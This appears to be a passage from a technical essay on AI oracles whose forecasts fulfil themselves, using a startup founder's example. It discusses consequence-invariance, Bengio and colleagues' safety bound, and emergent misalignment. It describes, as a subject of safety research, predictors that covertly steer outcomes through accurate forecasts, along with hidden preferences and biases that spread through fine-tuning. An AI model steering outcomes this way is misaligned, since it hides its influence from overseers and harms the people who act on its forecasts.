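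Even then, only the predictability of the outcome being forecast matters. An oracle that could already make a startup fail would not improve its score on the startup's prospects by emptying the world. Predictability also doesn't favour failure over success in itself, since forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally uncertain. Over long periods, though, irreversible outcomes are easier to predict than ones that people have to keep renewing. Suppose a founder asks whether her company will still exist in ten years, and the most an encouraging forecast can do is give it a 90% chance of surviving each year. Its chance of lasting all ten is then about 35%, which leaves the outcome very uncertain, whereas a company that closes in the first year stays closed. This is probably the best argument for taking the warning seriously, though it applies only where a forecast can bring the irreversible outcome about.

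### Whether a self-fulfilling forecast has to look acceptable

A forecast changes the world only through people's responses to it. Hudson and Treutlein conjecture that self-consistent forecasts are therefore likely to look good to the people who hear them. If a forecast says people will take an action that ends badly for them, they won't take it, and the forecast will be wrong. Hudson and Treutlein add that the usual danger of optimising for appearances is smaller here, because a forecast only has to look good enough for people to go along with it.

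The conjecture is most convincing for the worst cases, since hardly anyone would knowingly help fulfill a forecast of their own death. Hubinger and colleagues, including Hudson and Treutlein, reply that a model would have an incentive to search for predictable futures that seem good to observers, whether or not they are good, and people judge distant futures badly because those futures are complex and unfamiliar.

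Being more appealing than acceptance requires may not make a future more likely to be chosen, but a score maximiser still picks the most predictable future that people will accept, and their judgement screens out only the harms they can see. Suppose half of the highly predictable futures are harmful, and people accept every harmless one. If they recognise and reject nine in ten of the harmful ones, one in eleven of the remaining futures is harmful. If they recognise and reject only half, one in three is harmful.

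The conjecture also has a gap, which both papers acknowledge. Even with better judgement, people may act on a forecast they dislike because doing so is best for each of them individually. An investor who hears that the founder has a 10% chance of success does better by withdrawing, even if every investor would have preferred her to succeed.

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) makes this precise for groups whose members decide whether to cooperate. If nobody is indifferent between the options, a forecast of everyone's choices is self-fulfilling exactly when no member would do better by changing their own choice alone. Suppose a project needs three contributors and the oracle announces that nobody will contribute. One person's contribution would not be enough, so nobody contributes. The paper shows that a forecast that nobody will cooperate is always self-fulfilling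 when success takes more than one cooperator. In one of its examples, this is the only self-fulfilling forecast, although an inaccurate forecast would have led the whole group to succeed.

A forecast may also harm people other than those who act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines models that guide medical treatment. Suppose doctors withhold a helpful treatment from patients with a poor forecast because they believe it would be wasted on them. The patients then do badly, as the model predicted. The doctors were willing to act on the forecast, and they have no reason from the outcomes to doubt it.

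## The view that the choice is a hidden preference

Some researchers worry that when an oracle always announces 0.1, its tie-breaker amounts to a preference about the founder's future that nobody chose and nobody can detect from its forecasts. An adviser who wanted the founder to fail could tell her that her chance of success was 10%, and so could an adviser who wished her well but stopped at the first self-fulfilling forecast they found. Both forecasts would be accurate, so the advisers' records would look alike.

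### Freedom without a stated goal

In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who use its answers. They write that when several predictions would each be correct if made, even a purely predictive system is in effect free to choose which one to make.

They treat this freedom as a danger in itself. If the training objective accepts several answers, a hidden process in the network could select among them on any grounds without raising the loss. Their main example, which doesn't involve self-fulfilment, is a conditional probability whose condition is impossible. The probability of $B$ given $A$ is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of $A$. If $A$ is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the objective. Developers can avoid this problem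 by rejecting questions with contradictory assumptions, but that doesn't help with the founder's question, which contains no contradiction and still has more than one correct answer.

Hubinger and colleagues go further, arguing that a model which solves for a fixed point is selecting its output to influence the world, and that it steers toward an outcome its users neither asked for nor understand. They are less alarmed by a model that handles the recursion crudely, such as by assuming a prior over what predictors will announce or by simulating other predictors only to a certain depth. Even then, they worry that nobody knows which prior the model would use or what forecasts would result.

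Heitzig calls the selection rule a lever and fears that a capable system could exploit any such rule. The oracle might learn to use the rule to bring about outcomes it prefers, such as worlds that are easier to predict.

But if training rewards only accuracy, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss, so the network gets no signal to use the rule for a purpose. That signal would have to come from elsewhere, such as selection among deployed versions or other training that gave the same network goals. Heitzig's argument therefore shows where a preference could act, but not that the oracle has one. Oesterheld and colleagues, who attribute the choice to initialisation and search, could accept all of his argument.

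### Preference as a broken symmetry

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper also defines a goal-directed agent as one that "breaks an a priori symmetry" between outcomes, meaning that it prefers one of two outcomes even when nothing else separates them. A chess program has a goal in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with ordinary log loss has no such preference, but it would have one if its developers artificially gave one class twice the weight.

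The founder's case shows how much such a weight can do. Suppose the developers count every success twice. On past records in which 40% of companies succeed, the lowest loss is then at $0.8/1.4$, or about 0.57, instead of 0.4. If training continues on outcomes that the forecasts influence, but still ignores that influence, it can settle only where

$$p = \frac{2g(p)}{1+g(p)}.$$

The only solution is a forecast of about 0.97, at which the founder's real chance is about 0.94. Training reaches it from every starting point, so the double weight has removed the pessimistic answer. A weight of about 1.52 would have been enough. The developers can at least find this preference, because they wrote the weight into the loss.

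Without such a weight, the definition is harder to apply. When two outcomes tie on accuracy, a loose reading counts any tie-breaker as a preference, even a coin toss that decides the founder's future. Over many tosses each future comes up about equally often, which is a good reason to exclude the coin. But an oracle that always starts at 0.5 and corrects its forecast gives 0.1 every time, and it is not obvious that this oracle prefers anything either. The definition therefore needs a further test of what counts as a preference.

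Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent also needs a persistent state to keep track of its goal, because a goal is an arbitrary choice of what to value. Their proposed system would keep no memory from one question to the next. This protects against a biased tie-breaker less than it seems to, because the network uses the same weights for every question. A bias stored in the weights would affect each founder's forecast without any memory of the other forecasts.

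In *The Scientist AI*, a less technical account of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the same definition. They allow that the part of the system that estimates probabilities might end up with unstated preferences, but expect that making the system give explicit causal reasons would make these harder to hide. For a tie, the reasons might reveal very little. The oracle could truthfully explain that investors withdraw when they hear 0.1 and that companies without investors usually fail, which would justify a forecast of 0.1. An equally sound explanation would justify 0.9, and neither would show why the oracle gave one forecast and not the other.

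### Four tests on the founder's oracle

Economists usually infer preferences from a pattern of choices, because a single choice has too many possible explanations. Four patterns would help separate a preference for the founder's failure from other reasons for announcing 0.1.

A preference ranks outcomes, so adding or removing options cannot change the order of the others. A new option can change the choice only by becoming the favourite itself. Suppose the investors' reaction changes so that 0.3 and 0.85 also become self-consistent, 0.8 becomes stable, and 0.3 now separates the basins of 0.1 and 0.8. An oracle that starts at 0.5 and corrects its forecast used to end at 0.1 and now ends at 0.8. Both were available before, and the oracle chose neither new option, so it was not following a ranking. An oracle that always announces the lowest self-consistent number still announces 0.1.

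Suppose the question is reworded so that the founder asks how likely she is to fail. An oracle that favours failure should then announce 0.9. The lowest-number oracle announces 0.1 again, which gives her the better odds. Heitzig calls a rule value-symmetric if replacing every $p$ with $1-p$ makes no difference to the outcome. The oracle that starts at 0.5 behaves symmetrically in this sense, because $1-0.5$ is also 0.5.

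**Moving the numbers.** An oracle that prefers an outcome should keep choosing it even when the outcome's number or position among the alternatives changes. Suppose an oracle announces whichever self-consistent forecast is nearest to 0.4, the success rate in its training records. It announces 0.1 to the founder. If she asks about failure instead, the rate in the records is 0.6 and the nearest self-consistent forecast is 0.9, so the outcome is the same. Now suppose a strong competitor enters the market and the self-consistent forecasts fall to 0.02, 0.15 and 0.35. The investors still withdraw at the lowest forecast and stay at the highest, but the oracle now announces 0.35, so they stay. It chose 0.1 earlier because that was the forecast nearest to 0.4, not because it preferred that the founder fail.

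An oracle that wants a particular outcome will usually give up some accuracy to get it. Suppose the founder's investors become steadier, so that announcing $p$ gives her a $0.54+0.4p$ chance of success. The only self-consistent forecast is then 0.9. Announcing 0.8 would lower her chance to 0.86, but the forecast would be wrong by six percentage points and the expected quadratic penalty would rise from 0.090 to 0.124. An oracle that favoured her failure strongly enough would accept the larger penalty. An oracle that used its preference only to break ties between self-consistent forecasts would announce 0.9, because there is no other self-consistent forecast.

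| Tie-breaker | Keeps its ranking when options are added | Same outcome when the question is reworded | Same outcome when the numbers move | Gives up accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the forecast, starting from 0.5 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Announce the lowest self-consistent number | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Announce the self-consistent number nearest the training average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
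| Favour the founder's failure, but only in ties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Favour the founder's failure, even at a cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An inductive bias can therefore rank forecasts with perfect consistency yet never give up any accuracy for the one it ranks first. Any fixed ordering of the numbers from 0 to 1 is enough to produce this consistency, including orderings that have nothing to do with companies or investors.

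The oracle that favours failure only in ties is the hardest to classify. Its leaning fits the definition of an inductive bias, since it settles a question that accuracy leaves open, but it also favours the same outcome however the wording and numbers change. Whether to call this a preference is partly a matter of words. The cost test shows that the leaning has a limited reach, since most forecasts have only one correct answer and the oracle would leave those alone. In the founder's case, however, it could still lower her chance of success by eighty percentage points without losing any accuracy, so an oracle that fails the cost test can still do harm.

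Giving up accuracy doesn't prove a preference about the world either. Weight decay pulls the founder's forecast from 0.1 to about 0.11, where it is wrong by about half a percentage point. This error comes from a penalty on large weights, which is the same whatever happens to the company. The double weight on successes also reduces accuracy, and the developers would have to reword the question to find out whether it favours success or the answer "yes". If the question asked about failure instead, the forecast would still lean toward success if the double weight was attached to companies that succeed, but toward failure if it was attached to the answer "yes".

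A tester also has to guess what the oracle might prefer. A score maximiser trained with log loss announces about 0.975 to the founder, which looks like a preference for her success. After the competitor arrives, the same oracle would favour the future in which the investors leave, because a chance near 0.02 leaves less uncertainty than one near 0.35. Both choices fit a preference for predictable outcomes rather than for a particular outcome for the company, and the oracle sacrifices calibration to that preference every time it overstates. Someone who tested only for a preference for success or failure would have missed this.

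### Shuffling the future

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues formalize the idea of a broken symmetry. They start from a prior $P_0$ that gives a probability to every complete history of the world, past and future. A shuffle $\sigma$ is a reversible rearrangement of these histories that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event, so it can exchange two futures only if the prior makes them equally likely. For instance, if a fair coin will be tossed tomorrow, a shuffle may swap heads and tails in every history, as long as everything that depends on the coin changes to match.

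Write $Q(y\mid x)$ for the predictor's probability of $y$ given $x$, and $\sigma x$ and $\sigma y$ for the statements that describe the same events after the shuffle. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y\mid x) = Q(\sigma y\mid \sigma x)$$

for every allowed shuffle and every pair of questions it can answer. In other words, it may not treat two futures differently if the past and the prior treat them alike.

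Bengio and colleagues count relabelling tied fixed points as an allowed shuffle, provided the fixed points have equal prior probability. In the founder's case, suppose the prior makes the oracle equally likely to announce 0.1 or 0.9. One such shuffle swaps each future in which it announces 0.1 and the company fails with one in which it announces 0.9 and the company succeeds, and swaps the two less likely combinations in the same way. These swaps change no prior probability because each announcement comes true with its stated probability. When asked which of the two forecasts the founder will hear, a consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give them equal probability.

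Such a predictor cannot break the tie between self-fulfilling forecasts by itself. In the proposed design it never has to, because it only estimates how likely success would be *if* a given forecast were announced, and that probability has one value for each forecast. A separate program then picks the forecast to announce, using written criteria that people can audit.

Exact Bayesian reasoning satisfies the condition automatically. Given data $D$, the correct probability of $y$ is

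$$P_0(y\mid x, D)=\frac{P_0(x,\,y,\,D)}{P_0(x,\,D)}.$$

A shuffle doesn't change the data, because they come from the past, and it preserves the prior, so the fraction's numerator and denominator stay the same. A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also satisfies the condition, so invariance is not evidence of accuracy.

The condition also differs from consequence-blindness, which Hubinger and colleagues discuss as a possible safeguard. A consequence-blind predictor ignores every effect of a prediction on its own chance of coming true. They find this property hard to specify because a prediction can act through the people who read it, through other AI systems that anticipate it, or through similar predictors that reason in the same way. They also doubt that training alone would produce such a predictor. A consequence-invariant predictor may take all these effects into account, but it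 may not favour one of two futures that are equivalent under the prior.

Real networks will almost certainly violate the condition when training begins, because random weights produce lopsided errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply it to the training process rather than to each network. If one network is the mirror image of another, training must update them in mirror-image ways. This excludes objectives that reward outcomes. Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but an objective scores one higher because its forecasts make event $E_1$ likely, while the other's make $E_2$ likely. Swapping the two events should then reverse the scores, but an invariant objective must leave them unchanged.

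Even so, training that treats both forecasts alike can produce a network that favors one. If the initial weights are equally likely to lean toward 0.1 or 0.9, symmetric training preserves those odds across many runs, but any single network may still lean strongly one way. The random seed then determines the direction, rather than the developers' training procedure. The paper's bound on how often training yields a dangerous predictor therefore needs further assumptions.

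### A random walk steered by accurate forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a number $z$ that starts at 0 and moves one step right or left at each moment. Before each step, the predictor announces a probability $q$ that the step will be to the right, and the announcement influences the step:

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \begin{cases} \tfrac14 & \text{if } q<\tfrac14,\\ q & \text{if } \tfrac14\le q\le\tfrac34,\\ \tfrac34 & \text{if } q>\tfrac34.\end{cases}$$

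Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 makes itself true, so these forecasts are tied at every step. The published formula has an inequality reversed, which would make 1/2 the only self-consistent forecast. The version here matches the authors' description.

A predictor could use these ties to take the number almost anywhere. Suppose it announces 3/4 whenever $z$ is below 10, 1/4 whenever $z$ is above 10, and 1/2 at 10 itself. Below 10, the number then moves right three times out of four, an average of half a step per moment, so it takes about 20 moments to get from 0 to 10. In the long run, it spends about 78% of its time within one step of 10 and 93% within two. If the predictor always announced 1/2 instead, the number would wander, and after 100 moments it would typically be about ten steps from where it started.

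Every forecast along the way is calibrated. When the predictor forecasts 3/4, three quarters of the steps go right. It also needs no memory of a goal, because it needs only the number's current position.

Consequence-invariance rules this predictor out. The relevant shuffle is a mirror. It reverses all the random bits that determine the steps and replaces every announced $q$ with $1-q$, so each step right becomes a step left and position $z$ becomes $-z$. The random bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the prior over announcements is also uniform, the mirror preserves the prior, and an invariant predictor must satisfy

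$$Q(\text{right}\mid z) = Q(\text{left}\mid -z) = 1-Q(\text{right}\mid -z).$$

Let $b(z)=Q(\text{right}\mid z)-\tfrac12$ be the push to the right at position $z$. The equation then becomes

$$b(-z)=-b(z),$$

which also forces $b(0)=0$. Any push at one position requires an equal and opposite push at the mirror-image position.

The predictor that steers toward 10 breaks this rule. At $z=5$ it announces 3/4, so $b(5)=\tfrac14$, and the rule requires $b(-5)=-\tfrac14$, a push to the left. But the predictor pushes right at $-5$, because $-5$ is also below 10. It also pushes right at 0, where the rule allows no push. Any predictor that steers toward a target other than 0 from every side breaks the rule in the same way.

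### Where the symmetry gives no protection

A target that the mirror leaves in place, such as 0, is still allowed. Suppose the predictor announces 3/4 below 0, 1/4 above 0 and 1/2 at 0. The pushes at $z$ and $-z$ are equal and opposite, so the predictor passes, yet it holds the number near 0 as tightly as the other predictor held it near 10. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If staying near 0 were harmful, the symmetry would not prevent it.

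Pairs of targets remain possible for a similar reason. An invariant predictor may steer toward 10 when $z$ is positive and toward −10 when it is negative. The first step from 0 is equally likely to go up or down, and the forecasts then drive the number further in that direction. The predictor favors neither side, but it reliably produces a number far from 0. The mirror would therefore not protect a company whose only danger was a large move, up or down.

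More symmetries rule out more steering. In a second example, Bengio and colleagues bend the line into a circle and start the number at a random position. Rotating the circle preserves the prior, so an invariant predictor must make the same forecast everywhere. It could push the number steadily clockwise, but it could not make it stop at any particular place. This protection depends only on the random start and requires no assumption about which forecasts are likely.

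The mirror on the line does need that assumption. If the prior makes announcements more likely to push right than left, the mirror changes the prior and is no longer an allowed shuffle. Bengio and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the prior puts all its probability on one set of self-consistent forecasts. If those forecasts steer toward 10, a predictor that makes them agrees exactly with the Bayesian answer, which is always invariant, so the predictor that the example was meant to exclude now passes. They conclude that no definition satisfied by Bayesian reasoning can avoid depending on the prior.

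They intend to use a broad, neutral prior, for example one that favours short descriptions. But before any data arrive, such a prior could make 0.1 more probable than 0.9 as the founder's forecast, merely because of the language used to measure length. Swapping the two forecasts would then change the prior, and the condition would no longer require the predictor to treat them alike. Ordinary data could have the same effect if most published forecasts about startups were pessimistic and the predictor reasonably predicted that the next one would be as well.

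The condition is also difficult to check from outside. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a specification, not a practical test, because proving a violation requires an actual shuffle that moves the events in question. In the random walk, the mirror is easy to find. For the founder, someone would have to match every future in which her investors withdraw with an equally probable one in which they stay, including what happens to her employees, her competitors and the money that goes elsewhere. They would then have to put both versions of the question to the oracle.

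## Whether one network breaks many ties the same way

Suppose an oracle answers 10,000 different questions, each with two self-consistent forecasts, one of which leads to a worse outcome. If the network breaks each tie independently and leans neither way, about 5,000 questions end badly, and the total will rarely be more than 150 above or below that. If the network breaks every tie in favour of the worse outcome, all 10,000 end badly. Much of the dispute about tie-breaking therefore depends on whether a real network's choices would be scattered, and so mostly cancel out, or would all push the world in the same direction.

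### The argument that coordinated harm is rare

Very few of the patterns of output a network could produce would together cause a particular harm. Bengio argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals are an exponentially small fraction of possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, presents the theorem as part of a formal safety case in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

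The theorem assumes that the designers have named a harm $H$, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any single forecast if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ too much. (The log-odds of $H$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of $H$.) A predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a fixed allowance, compared with releasing no forecasts.

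Bengio and colleagues then group predictors by training loss into narrow bands of equal width. The loss is zero only for the honest posterior, the probabilities that exact Bayesian reasoning would give from the same prior and data. Predictors in one band are about equally far from the honest posterior, though they may be wrong about different things.

Two quantities give the bound. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation, before training begins. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If $\nu_t(B)$ is the probability that the predictor is in band $B$ after $t$ steps of training, then

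$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous})=\sum_B \nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The inequality holds because each band's dangerous share is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ and the probabilities of the bands sum to 1. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then training produces a dangerous predictor with probability at most one in a million.

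The bands limit each comparison to predictors of similar loss. Without them, a critic could object that dangerous predictors might be rare among random networks but common among accurate ones.

The proof is short, but it is hard to show that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small. For $C_{\text{bad}}$, Bengio and colleagues rely on consequence-invariance, which stops training from rewarding a predictor for the effects of its forecasts. Training could then favour dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature that it favours for other reasons. They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because a serious harm requires many errors that all support the same plan.

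Nobody can compute either quantity in practice. Random weights almost never give an accurate network, so researchers can't estimate the share of dangerous predictors in a low-loss band by drawing networks at random and counting. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Such a search could refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

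They illustrate the rarity with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would require the guardrail to pass a dangerous reply at 100 critical turns for each user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1 in 100 predictors in a band makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

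Bengio and colleagues add that the 1 in 100 is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume the errors are independent. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual share of predictors that produce the whole pattern, so it already accounts for any correlation between errors, whereas the figure of $10^{-20{,}000}$ assumes there is none.

### One flaw behind many errors

A network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because they all come from the same weights. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has a flaw that produces all 10,000 errors, such as treating every reassuring reply as harmless. The others make each error independently at a rate of about 0.9%. Each error then still occurs in 1 predictor in 100, as in the illustration, but the probability of all 10,000 is

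$$0.001+0.999\times0.009^{10{,}000}\approx 0.001.$$

A shared cause with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has replaced $10^{-20{,}000}$ with a floor of about 1 in 1,000.

Testers would have to look at pairs of errors to notice the flaw, because counting each error separately would not reveal it. Any two given errors occur together in about 1 predictor in 925, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the errors were independent.

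The floor depends on the flaw producing nearly every error. If a flawed predictor independently has a 99.9% chance of making each error, about one in 22,000 makes all 10,000. But few real harms would require every error. If 9,900 were enough, almost every flawed predictor would cause the harm.

The Scientist AI design makes shared causes more likely because it requires forecasts to reuse causal mechanisms learned from the past. This should help accuracy, but a mistake about one mechanism then affects every forecast that relies on it.

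Bengio and colleagues discuss one possible shared flaw, a systematic misreading of language that happens to favour the harm. They expect it to be rare because it would conflict with paraphrases and logical consequences of other statements, and the loss penalises such conflicts. This argument is reasonable for errors, but it does not rule out a consistent bias towards the lower of two self-consistent forecasts, since choosing the lower one need not conflict with anything in the data.

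### Whether the bound covers ties

The rarity argument is about departures from the honest posterior, and breaking a tie is not necessarily a departure. The proposed design has a separate program choose between tied forecasts, so a network could match the honest posterior exactly without breaking the founder's tie. The separate program might, for instance, choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm.

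Two systems could therefore contain the same perfect network and steer the founder in opposite directions. If the separate program chose badly enough, even the honest posterior and most predictors close to it would count as dangerous, because the definition depends on what happens after deployment. $R_{\text{shell}}$ could then be close to 1, in which case the bound would still hold but would not be useful.

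Bengio and colleagues rule out this case by separately assuming that deploying the honest posterior behind the guardrail stays within the risk allowance. They acknowledge that checking forecasts one at a time does not guarantee this, since many individually acceptable releases could add up to a large effect. Breaking many ties in the same direction could produce such an effect. If each of 10,000 forecasts raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.001 and the effects add, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

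A network that outputs only one number, like the founder's oracle, has to break the tie itself. The rarity argument is hard to apply to such a network because it depends partly on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In the simplest model in the paper's appendix, a predictor's departure from the honest posterior points in a random direction in a high-dimensional space, and it causes harm only if an unusually large share of its squared length lies in a few particular dimensions. If 10 of 10,000 dimensions matter for the harm, this share averages 0.1%, and the probability that it reaches 1% is at most about $3\times10^{-31}$.

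The appendix also warns that this sparsity can disappear if the loss barely changes along the harmful directions and those directions contain a large share of the predictors in the band. Ties meet the first condition because switching from one tied forecast to another leaves the loss unchanged. Networks with completely different tie-breaking patterns can therefore share a band. How common the aligned patterns are then depends on the distribution of initial weights and any side effects of training.

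### Counting bits for a hundred ties

A simplicity prior seems to favour alignment. The calculation here is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a network faces 100 two-way ties, and a common rule such as "always announce the lower number" takes 20 bits to describe. An irregular pattern of choices has no description shorter than a list with one bit for each tie, so it takes 100 bits. The prior gives the rule

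$$\frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-100}}=2^{80}\approx 10^{24}$$

times the weight of any one irregular pattern that someone specifies in advance.

The flaw in this argument is that nearly all of the $2^{100}$ possible patterns are irregular. Each has a weight of only about $2^{-100}$, but their total weight is about 1, while the rule's is about one millionth. In about 96% of the patterns, the network chooses the lower number in 40 to 60 of the 100 ties, so most of this weight belongs to patterns whose effects largely cancel.

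That total is too generous to the irregular patterns, because a program that reads its choices from a list also needs an instruction to do so. If the instruction takes $h$ bits, each list has a weight of $2^{-(100+h)}$ and all the lists together have a weight of about $2^{-h}$. The odds in favour of the rule, against all the irregular patterns combined, are then

$$\frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-h}}=2^{\,h-20}.$$

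If $h$ is 10, the irregular patterns together are 1,024 times as probable as the rule, and if $h$ is 30, the rule is 1,024 times as probable as they are. The formula doesn't include the number of ties, so with 1,000 ties instead of 100, the rule's odds against all the irregular patterns together would be the same, although its odds against any one of them would be far higher.

Nobody knows what $h$ would be for a real network, or whether a count of bits describes a real network well. An irregular pattern might add no complexity, since random initial weights already produce arbitrary outputs on questions outside the network's training. A common rule might also add none, if the network answers every question with the same search from the same starting point. A common rule, such as choosing the lower number, would not necessarily shift outcomes in the same direction, because the lower number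 can mean failure in one question and success in another. Only experiments can show which kind of pattern networks tend to produce.

### Networks that settle on one rule

The clearest evidence that a network can apply one rule everywhere comes from grammar. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. Two rules both fit the training examples: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules produce different questions from a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and only the main-auxiliary rule gives correct English.

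The researchers trained networks from 50 random seeds on each of several mixtures of data. All the networks were perfect on the familiar kinds of sentence. On sentences where the rules disagree, every run whose behaviour had been stable during training ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy, so it used one rule for all of them. With some mixtures, the seed determined which rule. Other runs swung between the rules and applied neither consistently.

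The variety of the training data determined whether networks learned a general rule. When the training set contained few distinct sentence structures, the networks memorised individual patterns. At intermediate levels of variety, their behaviour was unstable and differed between random seeds. An oracle trained on a wide range of questions might therefore be more likely to use the same tie-breaker across questions than one trained on a narrow range.

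The data that favoured one rule over the other came from a different task, copying statements unchanged, which only some training sets included. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, no network from any of the 50 seeds learned the main-verb rule. Ordinary training questions could similarly influence an oracle's tie-breaker, even if none of them involved a self-fulfilling forecast.

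The best-known evidence on the other side comes from planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They trained it further to output the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best described its outputs. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One included the cosine of a cosine, and none matched Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

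Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had a separate law for each sample. The same search found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the method works when there is a simple law to find. But the network could also have been using one rule too complicated for a short formula, in which case the search would have found a different rough approximation in each sample.

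*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) further weakens the case for separate laws. In a similar task, transformers learned a Newtonian model when their context was limited to the last two observations. With longer contexts, they fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. Fitting ellipses is also a general rule, so a network that fails to learn Newton's law may still apply the same rule to every orbit.

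### Agreement among similar questions

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether one network makes the same choice in many open cases. The researchers gave language models prompts that fit both a shallow pattern and a real task. In a shortened version of one prompt, the answers to three sums are 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. A model that continues the series will answer 4, while one that does the arithmetic will answer 8.

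They tested checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at different points in training. One model with 32 billion weights scored 81% on prompts like this after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its choices within this task changed together, from usually doing the arithmetic at the first of these checkpoints to following the shallow pattern on every question at the second, then back to usually doing the arithmetic at the third.

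Agreement between tasks was much weaker. In another test, the example prompts had reversed labels, so that a favourable film review counted as negative, and the model could either adopt the reversal or keep the usual meaning. Wen and colleagues measured whether checkpoints that adopted the reversal for one dataset also did so for others. The correlation was strong between paraphrased versions of the same dataset, but only 0.43 between two collections of film reviews and close to zero between judging sentiment and sorting texts by topic.

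These prompts aren't true ties, since the examples make one answer better. The correlations also describe how performance on whole datasets changed together during training, not how a finished network would break individual ties. Still, they suggest that a network's choices are most consistent across questions that share superficial cues. Larger models had higher average correlations between datasets, so larger networks might break ties more consistently.

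### How far a bias spreads

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, shows how a network's bias on one subject can spread to others. A model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice often gives bad advice on other subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread in five models.

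The more often a model gave unsafe answers about medicine, the more often it did so about home repairs. When the researchers plotted the two rates on a scale based on the normal distribution, the models lay close to a straight line, and much the same line fitted models from different developers. They found similarly close fits for 14 pairs of subjects, covering unsafe advice and flattery. Models flattered about as often on other subjects as on the one used in training.

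The method was less reliable at predicting a new model's behaviour. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the line typically explained about two thirds of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% of the variation in flattery. Unsafe advice spread less when they trained only the last three layers, while weight decay made little difference.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread has limits. Fine-tuned models behaved worse on questions that were closer to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour averaged −0.73. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven.

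Li and colleagues also looked for an internal signature of misalignment shared by all the fine-tuned models. The models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar signatures, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between the medical model and the model trained on insecure code was −0.04. Removing the code model's signature from the medical model made the medical model behave worse, so a single shared mechanism cannot have controlled bad behaviour in both.

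The size of such effects depends on details that developers might not think important. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but differences in response length explained much of the recovery. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that earlier fine-tuning can make the effects of later fine-tuning spread further, even when the two stages teach different behaviours.

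Unlike a tie, fine-tuning rewards the new behaviour on at least one subject, but the resulting bias can spread to questions where training favours neither answer. For example, training an oracle to sound cautious about medical treatments might also tilt its choice between 0.1 and 0.9 for the founder. If the pattern that Li and colleagues found holds for ties, the tilt would be strongest on questions that the network represents similarly to the medical ones.

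Ties may therefore fall into families, with a common tie-breaker inside each family and little agreement between families. Suppose the 10,000 questions form 100 families of 100, and all the ties in a family break the same way, with each family independently having an equal chance of good or bad outcomes. The number of bad outcomes then typically differs from 5,000 by about 500, compared with about 50 if every tie is independent. With ten families of 1,000, the typical difference is about 1,600. Even if good and bad outcomes balance overall, every member of a family gets the same result. If all startups belong to one family, the oracle could give every founder the pessimistic forecast while giving optimistic forecasts about banks.

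## Whether the choice can be known before deployment

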